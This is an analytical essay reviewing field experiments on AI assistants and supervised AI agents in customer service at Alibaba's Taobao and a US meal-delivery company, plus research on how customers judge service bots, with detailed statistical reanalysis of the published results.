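The study measures time away from a chat using message times. A worker counts as away if their next message goes to another customer, until they write in the first chat again. When the top fifth of workers used the assistant, their time away rose by about 24 percent. In the other fifths, it fell or showed no clear change. The rise came after the diagnosis, once the assistant had done its part, and half of top workers' departures were to chats that were just beginning. Their replies became about 9 percent slower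 overall and more than 15 percent slower in the later stages. Their customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to contact Taobao again within ten minutes, with no clear rise after that. This timing suggests that customers gave up on a slow chat and started another, rather than returning days later because a solution had failed.

This explanation is coherent, but Ni and colleagues call the evidence for it suggestive because nobody randomised how long workers spent away. The 24 percent rise in time away is also only weakly significant. More importantly, it seems too small to explain the drop in top workers' ratings. In the paper's data, a chat with twice as much time away has a rating about 0.16 points lower, so a 24 percent rise would go with a loss of about 0.05 points. Using the assistant lowered top workers' ratings by an estimated 1.5 points. Time away could explain most of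 that drop only if its true effect were many times larger than the pattern across chats suggests.

The evidence also doesn't support the other explanations, that top workers received harder problems or worse suggestions. The mix of problems, such as refunds and exchanges, stayed much the same in each fifth of workers after the test began. The assistant's diagnosis matched the category that the worker later recorded about as often for top workers as for the weakest.

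Top workers also do not seem to have trusted bad suggestions too readily, since they rarely used suggestions at all. In the survey, 62 percent of them called the suggestions helpful, compared with 71 percent of low-ranked workers. Workers in general, though, used 23 percent of suggestions that matched the recorded problem and 19 percent of those that did not. The matching relied on keywords and may have misclassified some good suggestions, but a four-point gap is little evidence of careful checking.

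Top workers took about 6.4 seconds to decide on a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for the lowest fifth, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. They therefore do not seem to have lost time by checking suggestions more thoroughly. During the test, top workers with the assistant had almost exactly as many chats open as top workers without it, so if the assistant did lead them to neglect some customers, a heavier load was not the reason.

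### How much of the pattern is luck

The paper's tables give reason to doubt both effects of the assistant that all of these explanations assume: a 0.8-point rise in ratings at the bottom and a 0.3-point fall at the top.

Luck may have contributed to the top workers' decline at the software firm, and it also affects which workers rank at the bottom. A worker who lands in the lowest fifth after a run of angry customers will usually do better the next month, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* describes how easily this improvement can be mistaken for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group. In simulations, *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)* found that splitting patients by their starting score artificially raised the average change in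 the low group and reduced it in the high group.

In Alibaba's experiment, the workers in the same fifth who did not get the assistant are an equivalent comparison group. If the estimates compare workers with and without the assistant in the same fifth, luck should cancel out. The next table shows the estimated effects beside the raw ratings of workers who had access.

| Fifth, by prior rating | Before | During the test | Raw change | Estimated effect | Raw change minus effect |
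|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 2.184 | 2.981 | +0.797 | +0.812 | −0.015 |
| Second | 2.881 | 3.145 | +0.264 | +0.185 | +0.079 |
| Third | 3.271 | 3.406 | +0.135 | +0.076 | +0.059 |
| Fourth | 3.637 | 3.666 | +0.029 | about −0.02 | about +0.05 |
| Top | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.162 | −0.283 | +0.121 |

If each estimate had subtracted the change among comparable workers without the assistant, the last column would show roughly how much those workers' ratings changed. Without the assistant, ratings would have fallen slightly in the lowest fifth and risen in the top fifth, whereas luck should have raised the lowest ratings and lowered the highest.

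The effect of luck can be roughly estimated. The average worker received about 37 ratings in the month before the test. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so chance alone would typically put a worker's monthly average off by about 1.8 ÷ √37, or 0.3 points. Judging by the spread between the fifths, chance accounts for about 20% of the variance in workers' averages. The lowest fifth started about one point below the mean, so it should have risen by about 0.2 points even without the assistant. The top fifth should have fallen by a little over 0.15 points, about as much as it did.

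Luck may well have mattered more than that in the highest and lowest fifths. The five estimated effects average 0.15 points if each fifth counts equally, but the effect for all workers together is 0.042. The most likely reason is that the lowest fifth supplied much less than a fifth of the rated data. A few angry customers can lower an average of ten ratings much more than an average of fifty, so workers with few ratings tend to end up in the extreme groups.

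The way the regression is set up would explain the odd last column. Leaving aside a few controls, the results by fifth appear to come from

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β_q AIᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where y is now a worker's average rating on a given day, α and δ are the worker's usual level and the day's effect on everyone, as before, and β_q is the effect of access in the worker's fifth, q. The equation has no term for how each fifth would have changed anyway. It subtracts the same daily changes from all five, and those come from the workers without the assistant taken together. Among them, the unlucky workers who recover offset the lucky ones who fall back, so regression to the mean almost vanishes from the comparison while remaining in each fifth of the workers with access.

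Suppose luck alone would raise ratings in the lowest fifth by 0.4 points, with or without the assistant, while the average for all workers without it rises by 0.06. The equation would then estimate an effect of 0.34 points even if the assistant had none. As Shahn shows in *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group* (2023), comparing the changes in different subgroups also requires that they would have changed in parallel without the treatment. Groups chosen because their last month was unusually good or bad are unlikely to meet this requirement.

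The estimated effects of using the assistant are also hard to believe. For workers in the lowest fifth, using it to send two short messages at the start of each chat is estimated to raise ratings by 2.14 points. That would take their average from 2.18 to 4.33, well above the 4.01 that the top fifth averaged before the test.

Ni and colleagues' one good reply is their report that the results also hold when they rank workers by other measures, such as service speed. Luck with customers' ratings should affect a ranking by speed much less, so this would be strong support if the gains in the lowest fifth stayed anywhere near 0.8 points. A simpler check would be to publish the ratings of workers without the assistant, for each fifth, before and during the test. The comparison of open chats and daily volumes already has that form.

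None of this affects the average results. Random assignment split the 5,940 workers into two groups with the same share of lucky and unlucky months, so the gain of 0.042 points and the lack of change in repeat contacts are both still valid. Weaker workers may also have gained more, since they used the assistant twice as often as top workers and had more to learn from it. But the size of their gain is uncertain, and it is unclear whether the assistant helped or hurt the top fifth. The evidence on time away and repeat contacts does not resolve this, because a month with patient customers and few interruptions would produce high ratings, few repeat contacts and short absences, and an ordinary month afterwards would look like a decline on all three measures.

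Ni and colleagues advise managers to give weaker workers priority for AI assistants and to be careful about how they introduce them to their best workers. Giving weaker workers priority is sensible even if the true gain is a fraction of the estimate. But before withholding an assistant from its best workers, a company should give it to a random half of them and compare the two halves.

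## An AI agent supervised by workers at Alibaba

By August 2024, Alibaba had moved from suggesting messages to workers to letting an AI agent talk to some Taobao customers itself. Wang and colleagues analysed a randomised test that ran from 15 to 31 August, in which Alibaba gave 302 workers an AI agent to supervise while 345 others kept handling every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats, including some from the two weeks before the test. The workers were freelancers who worked remotely and had about a year's experience on average.

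### How a chat moved through the system

Taobao sorted incoming chats into two kinds. AI-eligible chats, 5.8 percent of the total, concerned standardised problems that the AI agent could in principle resolve alone. The other 94.2 percent were AI-ineligible and were handled entirely by workers. About 55 percent of the eligible chats were about payments, which accounted for only 7 percent of all Taobao's chats. After-sales problems made up nearly half of all chats but only about an eighth of the eligible ones. Taobao labelled chats the same way for both groups of workers, so the researchers could compare eligible chats that used the AI agent with those that workers handled themselves.

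The AI agent ran on a large language model. It inferred the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, asked questions to identify it more precisely, and then proposed a solution from the same written procedures that workers follow.

In one chat in the paper, a customer had paid 653 yuan but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent wrongly guessed that the question was about a closed transaction, then apologised. When the customer sent a screenshot, it replied with a standard message that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over, found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request, and refunded the rest.

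Two algorithms monitored the chats and alerted workers to possible problems. One checked for signs of frustration in the customer's wording, or doubts about who was serving them, and its alerts led to what Wang and colleagues call emotional escalations. The other checked whether the customer had moved on to a problem outside the eligible categories, and its alerts led to technical escalations. A worker who took over a chat, with or without an alert, had to finish it.

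Workers earned a fixed amount per ineligible chat, multiplied by a bonus for quality. Eligible chats paid the same whether the worker or the AI agent did the work, and the paper mentions no quality bonus for them. If there was none, workers had little financial reason to take care when rescuing a failing chat.

### Faster service and lower ratings

The next table gives the effects of supervising the AI agent, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

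| | Eligible chats | Ineligible chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat duration | −15.5% (−20.6 to −10.0) | −1.8% (−3.1 to −0.4) | −3.1% (−4.5 to −1.8) |
| Mean customer rating | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |
| Repeat contacts within seven days, in points | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) |

The paper reports slightly larger time savings, 16.8 percent for eligible chats and 3.2 percent overall, because it treats changes in the logarithm of duration as percentage changes. A coefficient of −0.168 corresponds exactly to a fall of 1 − e^(−0.168), or 15.5 percent. The difference hardly matters here, but it becomes large for bigger effects.

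The drop in ratings on eligible chats is equivalent to two in five customers each giving one star less. Some customers who got the AI agent probably also had to come back more often, so Wang and colleagues are too generous in concluding that it had little effect on whether problems were solved. They base that conclusion on the rise in repeat contacts on these chats not being statistically significant. But the plausible range includes a rise of five percentage points, so the arrangement would fail a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin. When the researchers grouped the same data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

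The evidence for all chats together is much better, and makes it unlikely that ratings fell by more than 0.01 points or that repeat contacts rose by more than about one percentage point.

### How the loss and the gain cancelled out

The overall rating held up because the AI agent served so few customers. Weighting each effect by its share of chats gives

0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 = −0.024 + 0.086 = +0.062 points,

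close to the direct estimate of 0.055. Ineligible chats outnumber eligible ones by 16 to 1, so a gain of only 0.025 points on them would have been enough to offset the loss.

An average like this can hide a badly served minority. The customers with eligible problems got worse service, and better service for other people did nothing for them. The balance also depends on the share of chats that go to the AI agent. If both effects stayed the same size, the overall rating would start to fall once eligible chats passed about 18 percent of the total:

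0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 0.412) = 0.18.

The effects might change in size if a company gave more chats to the AI agent, because this would also free more of its workers' time. Still, a company could run a small pilot, see no change in its average rating, and then damage its service by expanding the same system.

Weighted in the same way, the ineligible chats also account for nearly two-thirds of the overall reduction in duration, though the AI agent never handled them. The AI agent finished about 35 percent of its own chats without a worker, or only 2 percent of all the chats that supervising workers were responsible for.

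The paper does not report chats per hour, which a manager would need to work out the labour savings. Workers had 3.14 chats open on average, and the AI agent did not change this. With chats averaging 462 seconds, the formula for a busy worker gives about 24.5 chats an hour without the AI agent and 25.2 with it. But Taobao assigned chats without regard to how quickly each worker was finishing them, so even this small increase is uncertain. Workers may have spent some of the time they saved on serving the remaining customers better.

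### Why workers' other chats improved

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement on ineligible chats to attention. Workers who supervised the AI agent switched from these chats to others slightly less often, by 0.15 times per chat. They also spent 6 seconds less away from each chat, a reduction of about 3 percent relative to the average of 213 seconds.

By a rough calculation, the AI agent could have freed that much time. During the 17 days, it completed about 13 chats per supervising worker. An average chat takes about four minutes of a worker's active time, so the agent saved each worker just under an hour. Six seconds on each of the roughly 540 ineligible chats that a worker handled in the same period also comes to just under an hour. The agent also saved some time by starting the roughly 25 chats per worker that later escalated, though watching it took time too.

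Six seconds is much less likely to explain a 0.09-point rise in ratings. Based on the link Ni and colleagues found between time away and ratings on Taobao, a 3 percent reduction should raise ratings by less than 0.01 points.

Part of the gain in ratings may be luck. Before the test, the supervising workers' ratings averaged 3.54, against 3.57 for the others. Difference-in-differences treats that gap as permanent. If the supervising workers had just had a bad fortnight, their recovery would be counted as an effect of the AI agent, which could add as much as 0.03 points to the estimate. The hourly analysis gives a smaller gain of 0.058 points, with a plausible range that starts just above zero.

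Pay may explain some of the rest. If only the ineligible chats carried a quality bonus, supervising workers had good reason to leave the eligible chats to the AI agent and focus on the ineligible ones. The gain would still be real, but another company could not expect it without a similar pay scheme. A company might also lose the gain if it used the freed time to give each worker more customers, since Alibaba's workers had the same number of chats open as before.

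### Four ways an eligible chat could end

To find out which chats accounted for the lower ratings, the researchers divided the AI agent's chats into four groups: those it finished alone, technical escalations, emotional escalations, and chats that workers took over on their own initiative. The comparison workers' chats could not be grouped this way because they did not involve the AI agent, so the researchers paired each of the AI agent's chats with a similar one that a worker had handled throughout.

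They matched chats on the customer's history, the worker's past performance and the type of problem. They also matched on a language model's scores for negative feeling and urgency in the customer's first message, so that the customers in each pair started in a similar mood. They found matches for 11,069 of the AI agent's 11,507 chats. The changes in the next table are relative to the matched chats.

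| How the chat ended | Share | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.858 | −0.6 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | −0.007 | +0.4 |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 |

These durations are again exact conversions. The paper reports chats that the AI agent finished alone as 64.6 percent shorter, technical escalations as 19.1 percent longer, emotional escalations as 40.8 percent longer and workers' own takeovers as 9.5 percent longer.

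Two-thirds of the chats that Taobao had selected as simple enough for the AI agent still needed a worker. In technical escalations, customers waited longer but were about as satisfied as if a worker had served them from the start. The plausible effect on satisfaction ranged from a loss of 0.18 points to a gain of 0.17. Emotional escalations had poor results on every measure.

Multiplying each group's share by its change in rating shows how much it contributed to the overall loss:

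- AI agent finished alone: 0.350 × (−0.858) = −0.300
- technical escalation: 0.441 × (−0.007) = −0.003
- emotional escalation: 0.086 × (−0.928) = −0.080
- worker took over unprompted: 0.123 × (−0.524) = −0.064

The total is −0.447, reasonably close to the −0.412 from the randomised comparison. The same sum matches the randomised estimates less closely for the other measures. It gives a reduction in duration of about 9 percent rather than 15.5 percent, and almost no change in repeat contacts rather than a rise of 2.3 points.

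Two-thirds of the lost rating therefore comes from chats in which nothing seemed to go wrong. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, told Tuck School of Business that the key finding is that a worker's rescue may not help once a customer is very unhappy. That matters for those customers, but rescuing every emotional escalation perfectly would recover less than a fifth of the loss.

Customers served by the AI agent alone were no more likely to return with the same problem, so the paper suggests that they disliked how it communicated. This is plausible, and some may have wanted a person. But neither the repeat contact rate nor the algorithms would detect a customer who left without a useful answer. A chat that ends in half the usual time could mean that the service was efficient or that the customer lost patience.

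### What matching can and cannot correct

Alibaba randomised which workers supervised the AI agent, but not how the chats ended. Matching makes the chats similar at the start, but the groups depend on what happened later. Every customer in the emotional escalations had become frustrated, while many of the customers they were matched with stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have become just as annoyed with a worker, so the comparison probably overstates the harm that the AI agent did in this group.

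For chats that the AI agent finished alone, the bias should be in the opposite direction. In these chats, the customer showed no obvious frustration and kept to the original problem, so a worker would probably have earned better ratings on them than on the average matched chat. The true loss from leaving them to the AI agent may therefore be larger than 0.858 points.

The average rating also depends on who chose to rate. Customers rated 15 to 17 percent of chats in three of the groups and their matches, but 23 percent of emotional escalations and their matches combined. If the matched customers rated at the usual 17 percent, about 30 percent of those in emotional escalations must have left a rating. Angry customers may have been especially likely to rate, which would make the average look worse than the typical experience. The rise in repeat contacts is better evidence of harm because it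 covers every customer, although the comparison is still between frustrated customers and a calmer group.

### Taking over too late

Emotional escalations usually came late in the chat. Going by the published averages, a worker took over after the customer and the AI agent had exchanged about seven rounds of messages, compared with about three for technical escalations and between three and four when workers stepped in unprompted. Customers' messages were also more negative by the time of an emotional escalation.

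Wang and colleagues found that workers then put in less effort. The table covers only what workers did after taking over. A language model scored the content of their messages, and its scores matched those of human judges on more than 90 percent of a sample of 500 chats.

| | Technical escalation | Emotional escalation | Worker took over unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
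| Average delay before replying, in seconds | 20.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 |
| Information seeking (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Quality of solutions offered (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats with proactive help | 57% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Workers were as sympathetic to these customers as to others, but they asked fewer questions, offered poorer solutions and took the initiative less often. The paper attributes this to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when they believe their efforts make no difference. Workers presumably learn that a customer who has argued with software for seven rounds will give a low rating whatever the worker does.

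The differences are real but mostly modest, and they have other possible explanations. After seven rounds, the customer has already answered many of the questions a worker would ask. An angry customer may also leave before the worker can offer much. Workers who earned no quality bonus on these chats would have had little to gain from extra effort, even if they thought the customer could be won back. The paper also cites workers' smaller share of the conversation (43 percent of rounds, compared with 65 percent in technical escalations) as a sign of disengagement, but most of that difference arises automatically because the AI agent talked for longer.

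Earlier takeovers seem to help, although the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Ratings fell by 0.524 points when workers stepped in unprompted and by 0.928 in emotional escalations, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap in repeat contacts is too large to be due to chance, but workers chose which chats to take and may have chosen ones they could still save. Timing also can't be the whole explanation, because technical escalations came equally early and had no loss in ratings. Alibaba could test timing directly by randomising how soon the algorithm alerts the worker, for example at the first mild complaint in half the chats and at its usual threshold in the rest.

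Alerting workers earlier would require software that detects frustration while it is still mild. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports on an AI agent that questions customers in distress and routes them to the right team. More than 90 percent of its handoffs were correct, and it made more than 90 percent of the handoffs it should have made. But automated and human ratings agreed only about 60 percent of the time on subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration. In the Alibaba study, agreement was 87 percent for the language model that researchers used afterwards to score customers' mood in each round. That model is much newer than the 2024 AI agent, which suggests that a current monitoring algorithm could give workers more warning.

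Sometimes a customer's words don't reveal frustration. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) describes a clinical phone call in which a patient says "No" twice, eighteen turns apart. Listeners heard frustration only the second time, a difference that a transcript cannot show. In another call, two leading AI models recognised a patient's frustration from the audio but missed it in the text. A phone service can use the customer's voice, but a chat service like Taobao's has only what customers type and how quickly they type it.

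### Specialised or mixed supervisors

Alibaba's workers supervised the AI agent while serving their own customers. Someone with three chats open will often miss the first signs of trouble in a fourth. Specialised supervisors, who only watch the AI agent and take over when it fails, might notice problems sooner and respond with more energy.

They would also spend their days dealing with customers whom the AI had just failed to help. Wang and colleagues warn of emotional exhaustion, and expect supervisors who no longer serve customers from start to finish to gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems. Lu told Tuck School of Business that a company choosing this approach should offer these workers extra training, incentives and recognition.

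The paper favours neither design, and the experiment cannot show which is better because no worker had a specialised role. Emotional escalations under the AI agent lowered the average rating across all chats by about 0.005 points (0.058 × 0.086 × 0.928), while the improvement in workers' other chats raised it by 0.086. At Alibaba's scale of use, giving up that improvement for better rescues would make no sense.

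But the improvement might survive specialisation. If it came from workers having more time for the customers they kept, it could last as long as the company assigned enough people to those customers. It would disappear if the company created the supervisory jobs by reducing the rest of the staff. A trial comparing groups of workers who do both jobs with groups of specialists, with the same total hours in each, would show which happens.

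There is also some evidence against leaving workers to react to the AI's failures. *Reactive Oversight vs. Informed Reliance* (Lin, Lan and Fu, 2025) reports a field experiment on a large e-commerce platform in which service was better under "informed reliance" than under "reactive oversight". The advantage was greatest for complex problems and for customers who had not yet bought anything. Language models judged the service quality, so customers might not have given higher ratings.

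### An AI agent from 2024

Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the test ended, so there are no randomised results on how customers or workers adapted over a longer period. The experiment also tested an AI agent built in May 2024, and the technology has changed since, so the results cannot support Lu's statement in 2026 that companies were still "far from being able to automate customer service completely".

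Some of the study's results will be more out of date than others. A newer AI agent should need fewer technical escalations, since it can more easily follow a customer from one problem to the next. It should also be less likely to send a standard reply to a customer who has just explained why that reply is wrong. However, the largest loss in ratings came from chats that the 2024 AI agent completed without help. Better models should reduce that loss if customers were reacting to poor answers. But if customers wanted a person, a more capable AI agent would leave more of them dissatisfied, because it would finish more chats alone.

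## Workers who take over after a chatbot, and how customers judge bots

At Alibaba, the workers who stepped in when chats were failing were already responsible for them. At many other companies, a chatbot answers customers first and workers take over from it, and those workers may have an AI assistant of their own. A customer can then deal with two AI systems in one visit while knowing about only the first. Zhang and Narayandas (2025) studied such a company in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* and found that after the chatbot had failed, the assistant's main benefit, speed, could be a disadvantage for the worker.

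### Suggested replies at a meal delivery company

The company sells weekly subscriptions to ready-cooked meals in the United States. In 2021 it gave its chat workers a tool that suggested the next reply based on the conversation. The tool's maker, L.ai, which grew out of a text-message crisis helpline, had trained it on more than 3 million service conversations. The suggestions followed a set pattern of an offer to help, an apology, a phrase acknowledging the customer's feelings, and thanks. The company did not tell customers that AI was involved.

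Each worker got the tool on a randomly chosen date between 18 January and 29 September 2021, and heard about it only the day before. The data cover 138 workers and 256,934 chats. Random dates make the comparison fairer than in the software firm's rollout, but everyone had the tool by the end, so workers with the tool can be compared only with those still waiting for it.

Workers with the tool replied to each message 22 percent faster, with a plausible range of 16 to 28 percent. Software also scored how positive the customer's first and last messages were, on a scale with a maximum of 2. The tool raised the final score by 0.45 points, after adjusting for the first. Two other methods, which allow for effects that change over time, also showed improvements, but the sizes varied, with time savings of 16 and 33 percent and sentiment gains of 0.28 and 0.42 points.

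The study's two measures of productivity, reply speed and customer sentiment, are not close to resolutions per hour. Workers with the tool sent more messages, so faster replies did not necessarily mean shorter chats. Sentiment also tends to overstate quality, because customers often end with "thank you", and at the software firm a warmer tone did not lead to a better net promoter score.

Zhang and Narayandas also report that workers expressed more empathy when they had the tool. They had Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, mark whether each of the workers' messages expressed empathy, gave information or offered a solution. All three became more common with the tool, and empathy increased the most. But each chat was scored by its number of messages of each kind, so the scores could rise just because a worker sent more messages. The instructions to Llama were also inconsistent. They warned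 that a plain "thank you" was not empathetic enough, yet one of their examples labelled "Thank you. Let me check that here. One moment." as empathetic. A tool that supplies apologies and thanks would raise such a score whether or not customers felt better understood.

New workers gained the most. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* highlights a 70.3 percent cut in reply time for a brand-new worker, but that figure is a projection for a hypothetical person. When the researchers split the real workers at the median of 190 days in the job, replies became about 36 percent faster for the newer half and 28 percent faster for the longer-serving half. Customer sentiment rose by 0.48 points for the newer half and 0.29 points for the longer-serving half, though the second increase was not statistically significant. Experienced workers therefore also saved a good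 deal of time, unlike those at the software firm.

The tool's effect also depended on why the customer made contact. Customers who wanted to cancel became 0.41 points more positive with the tool. One of them was leaving because of dietary restrictions, and the tool prompted the worker to offer a low-fat plan. For customers with repeat complaints, workers cut their reply times the most and gave more information, but offered no more solutions than before. One customer kept getting the wrong delivery after the company opened a new fulfilment centre. The AI could identify the cause, but the company offered credits, which the customer called "not a solution".

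According to the Harvard summary, sentiment barely improved in repeat complaints. The regression behind it gives a gain of about 0.26 points, which is smaller than for cancellations, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the tool helped less. The explanation that better wording can't fix a problem in the warehouse is still sensible, and it fits the results for Alibaba's assistant, which raised ratings slightly without reducing repeat contacts.

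The tool also changed the workers' mood. In a companion paper, *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), Zhang and Narayandas used a daily survey in which workers rated their happiness on a seven-point scale. Those who worked only in chat became about two points happier with the tool, a suspiciously large effect. Those who also answered phone calls or e-mails became about one point less happy, and the drop came when they worked without the tool. The researchers think these workers had got used to the help and missed it. A company that tries a tool in one channel should therefore check morale in the others.

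### Fast replies after a failed chatbot

Some customers reached a worker only after the chatbot had failed to understand them. If an AI-assisted worker then answered very quickly, these customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Their sentiment improved more when the worker took longer to reply.

The customer has just learned that the website's software does not understand the problem, so an instant, neatly worded answer looks like another one from the software, while a pause suggests that a person is reading.

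Workers also used a smaller share of suggestions in these chats, a drop of 1.8 percentage points. They may have lost some faith in AI after seeing the chatbot fail, or they may have guessed that the customer had. The researchers could not tell which. The drop is small, and it may partly reflect workers editing suggestions more often, because a suggestion counted as used only if the worker sent it exactly as written.

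The evidence for slower replies is weaker than the evidence for the tool itself, because the company randomised when workers got the tool but not how quickly they answered. Workers who replied slowly may have read the failed conversation first, so customers may have liked the better answer rather than the wait. The company could separate the effect of the wait from that of the answer by delaying finished replies for a few seconds in a random half of these chats.

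Even if delay works, it is an odd remedy, because it makes customers wait longer to convince them that they are dealing with a person, which is already true. Zhang and Narayandas also suggest telling customers that a person is now in charge and that AI only offers suggestions. This adds no delay and is more honest, but it reveals the second AI system to customers who might object to it. A trial could compare the message with the delay.

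### The same service from a bot and from a person

In *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023) report that people rate identical service lower when they think a bot provides it. They use "service bots" for both chatbots and physical robots.

*Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (Boegershausen, Castelo and colleagues, 2023) describes six field and laboratory experiments. The researchers randomly assigned people to a bot or a person. In one experiment, a humanoid robot called Pepper took orders at a Dutch coffee shop. Others involved online services such as hotel bookings and phone plans. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot they were about to deal with was human, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers*. This let them change what customers believed while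 keeping the service the same.

Science Says' *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a summary for marketers, reports that satisfaction and willingness to recommend were 8.8 percent lower with the robot in the coffee shop, and 8.46 percent lower online when people heard that a bot had served them. The online result is better evidence that the label matters, because a robot taking a coffee order differs from a barista in many ways besides the label. Knowledge at Wharton's *The Wharton Blueprint for Effective AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a figure of 8.5 percent, but this appears to be the same online result rounded rather than a second confirmation.

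An 8.5 percent penalty for the label would take about 0.3 points off Taobao's average rating before the supervised test, which was about 3.55. Chats that the AI agent finished alone lost 0.86 points. If the label carried the same penalty on Taobao, which is a large assumption, it would explain about a third of that loss, and the AI agent's conduct would explain most of the rest.

Castelo and colleagues attribute the penalty to customers' belief that companies automate to cut costs at the customer's expense. Consistent with this, the gap almost disappeared, falling to 0.39 percent, when customers served by the bot got a 20 percent discount and those served by a person paid full price. But a discount could make up for almost any complaint, so this result alone does not show that resentment about cost-cutting caused the penalty.

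They also found that the penalty reversed when the bot was clearly better. Customers who got immediate answers from a bot were up to 55 percent more satisfied than those who waited for slower replies from a person. People evidently still notice good service when it is labeled as coming from a bot. The slow human replies made it easier for the bot to do better, though many real queues are slow too.

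How a bot presents itself can add to the penalty. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021), in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, found that angry customers were less satisfied with chatbots that had human traits, because the traits raised expectations that the bots failed to meet. Friendliness can still lower satisfaction now that models are more fluent. In an experiment with 386 people in *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), average satisfaction was 4.91 when the AI made small talk and 5.79 when it did not. However, participants read a scripted dialogue, and people with a real problem might be even less patient with small talk, or might welcome it.

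A company that hid its bot to avoid the penalty would learn little about a service it has to run openly. The trial in *Selling in the Wild* (2026) instead compares a sales chatbot that discloses it is an AI with a worker shown by first name, because a website could deploy either one. The ratings in such a comparison reflect both the bot's conduct and how customers feel about dealing with a bot.

### Choosing between a chatbot and a queue

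Customers also judge bots before using them, when they decide whether to try the chatbot or wait for a person. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, began with a survey in which 400 people described a recent contact with a chatbot or a human agent. The ranges in the table come from two rounds of this survey.

| | Chatbot | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
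| Problem resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Customers may have taken different problems to chatbots and human workers, and a frustrating chatbot is easier to remember than one that worked. Still, the survey shows that customers see a choice between quick access to a chatbot that will probably fail and a wait for a person who will probably succeed.

The researchers turned this into an experiment. A participant could queue for a worker, who always solved the problem, or go straight to a chatbot that solved it with a known probability, p. If the chatbot failed, the participant had to join a queue and see a worker anyway. When each stage lasts 20 seconds, the average times are

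worker: 20 + 20 = 40 seconds

chatbot: 20 + (1 − p) × (20 + 20) seconds.

The two options take the same average time when p is 0.5. A chatbot that succeeds 75 percent of the time takes an average of 30 seconds, while one that succeeds 40 percent of the time takes 44 seconds and is the slower choice. With success rates like those in the survey, customers who avoid the chatbot may simply be saving time.

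But participants also avoided the chatbot when it was faster. Each made 33 choices with different times and probabilities, then sat through three of them, picked at random, for fixed pay. Among the 597 who passed the checks, the share choosing the chatbot when it saved time was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than if they had cared only about saving time.

To find out why, Kagan and colleagues removed parts of the choice. One group saw two unnamed channels with no uncertainty, and knew in advance that the second channel had two stages. People who cared only about time would have picked the two-stage channel in 5.5 of every 11 choices. Participants picked it about 4.4 times, so they disliked being passed from one stage to another even when no bot was involved. They picked it even less often when it carried a risk of failure. Calling the channels "chatbot" and "live agent" made no clear difference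 when the stages averaged 20 seconds, but it reduced use of the chatbot further when they averaged 40 seconds.

In two smaller tests, the bot and the person performed equally well and followed the same process. About half of participants chose the person (56 of 113 in the first test and 49 of 100 in the second). These samples are too small to show that people were indifferent, since with 100 participants the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 59 percent. The setting was also artificial, because the "live agent" was only a set of prompts on a screen. When research assistants played the worker in a real chat, participants were somewhat more reluctant to use the bot.

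These results are compatible with the penalty that Castelo and colleagues found, because a customer may choose a bot to save time and still rate the company lower for using one. The channel experiment also involved no company that participants could suspect of saving money at their expense.

Much of customers' reluctance to use chatbots comes from the process, which managers can change more easily than people's feelings about machines. Showing customers the average time in each channel increased use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, it helped if the chatbot told customers that it could not solve a problem instead of always offering an answer. The researchers also recommend moving customers up the queue after a chatbot has failed them. In their model, such changes cut staffing costs by up to 19.7 percent in moderately busy systems, but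 nobody has tested that figure in a working contact centre.

These remedies are also much cheaper than a discount. Kagan and colleagues cite an estimate that a chatbot saves up to $0.70 per contact, while 20 percent off a $50 order costs $10.

### Whether better bots close the gap

Customers' reactions depend on what the bot replaces. In *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a large telecommunications company that replaced its older automated phone system, not its workers, with AI that understood speech. At first, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for workers more often. Both effects faded, while complaints fell and stayed lower. Callers with complex requests seem to have learned to use the system, since they complained less as they gained experience with it. Callers asked for workers and complained more often when the AI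 misheard them. A pilot of a few weeks could have missed that the extra demand for workers was temporary.

There is little direct evidence on whether the penalty has shrunk since then. *Human Versus Robot*, a 2025 field experiment with 200 hotel guests, found no difference in satisfaction between a robot and a person giving out information. A sample of that size could miss a modest penalty, and telling a guest about the hotel is much easier than sorting out a disputed refund. Measuring the change would require running the same test on an older and a newer AI agent, which none of these experiments did.

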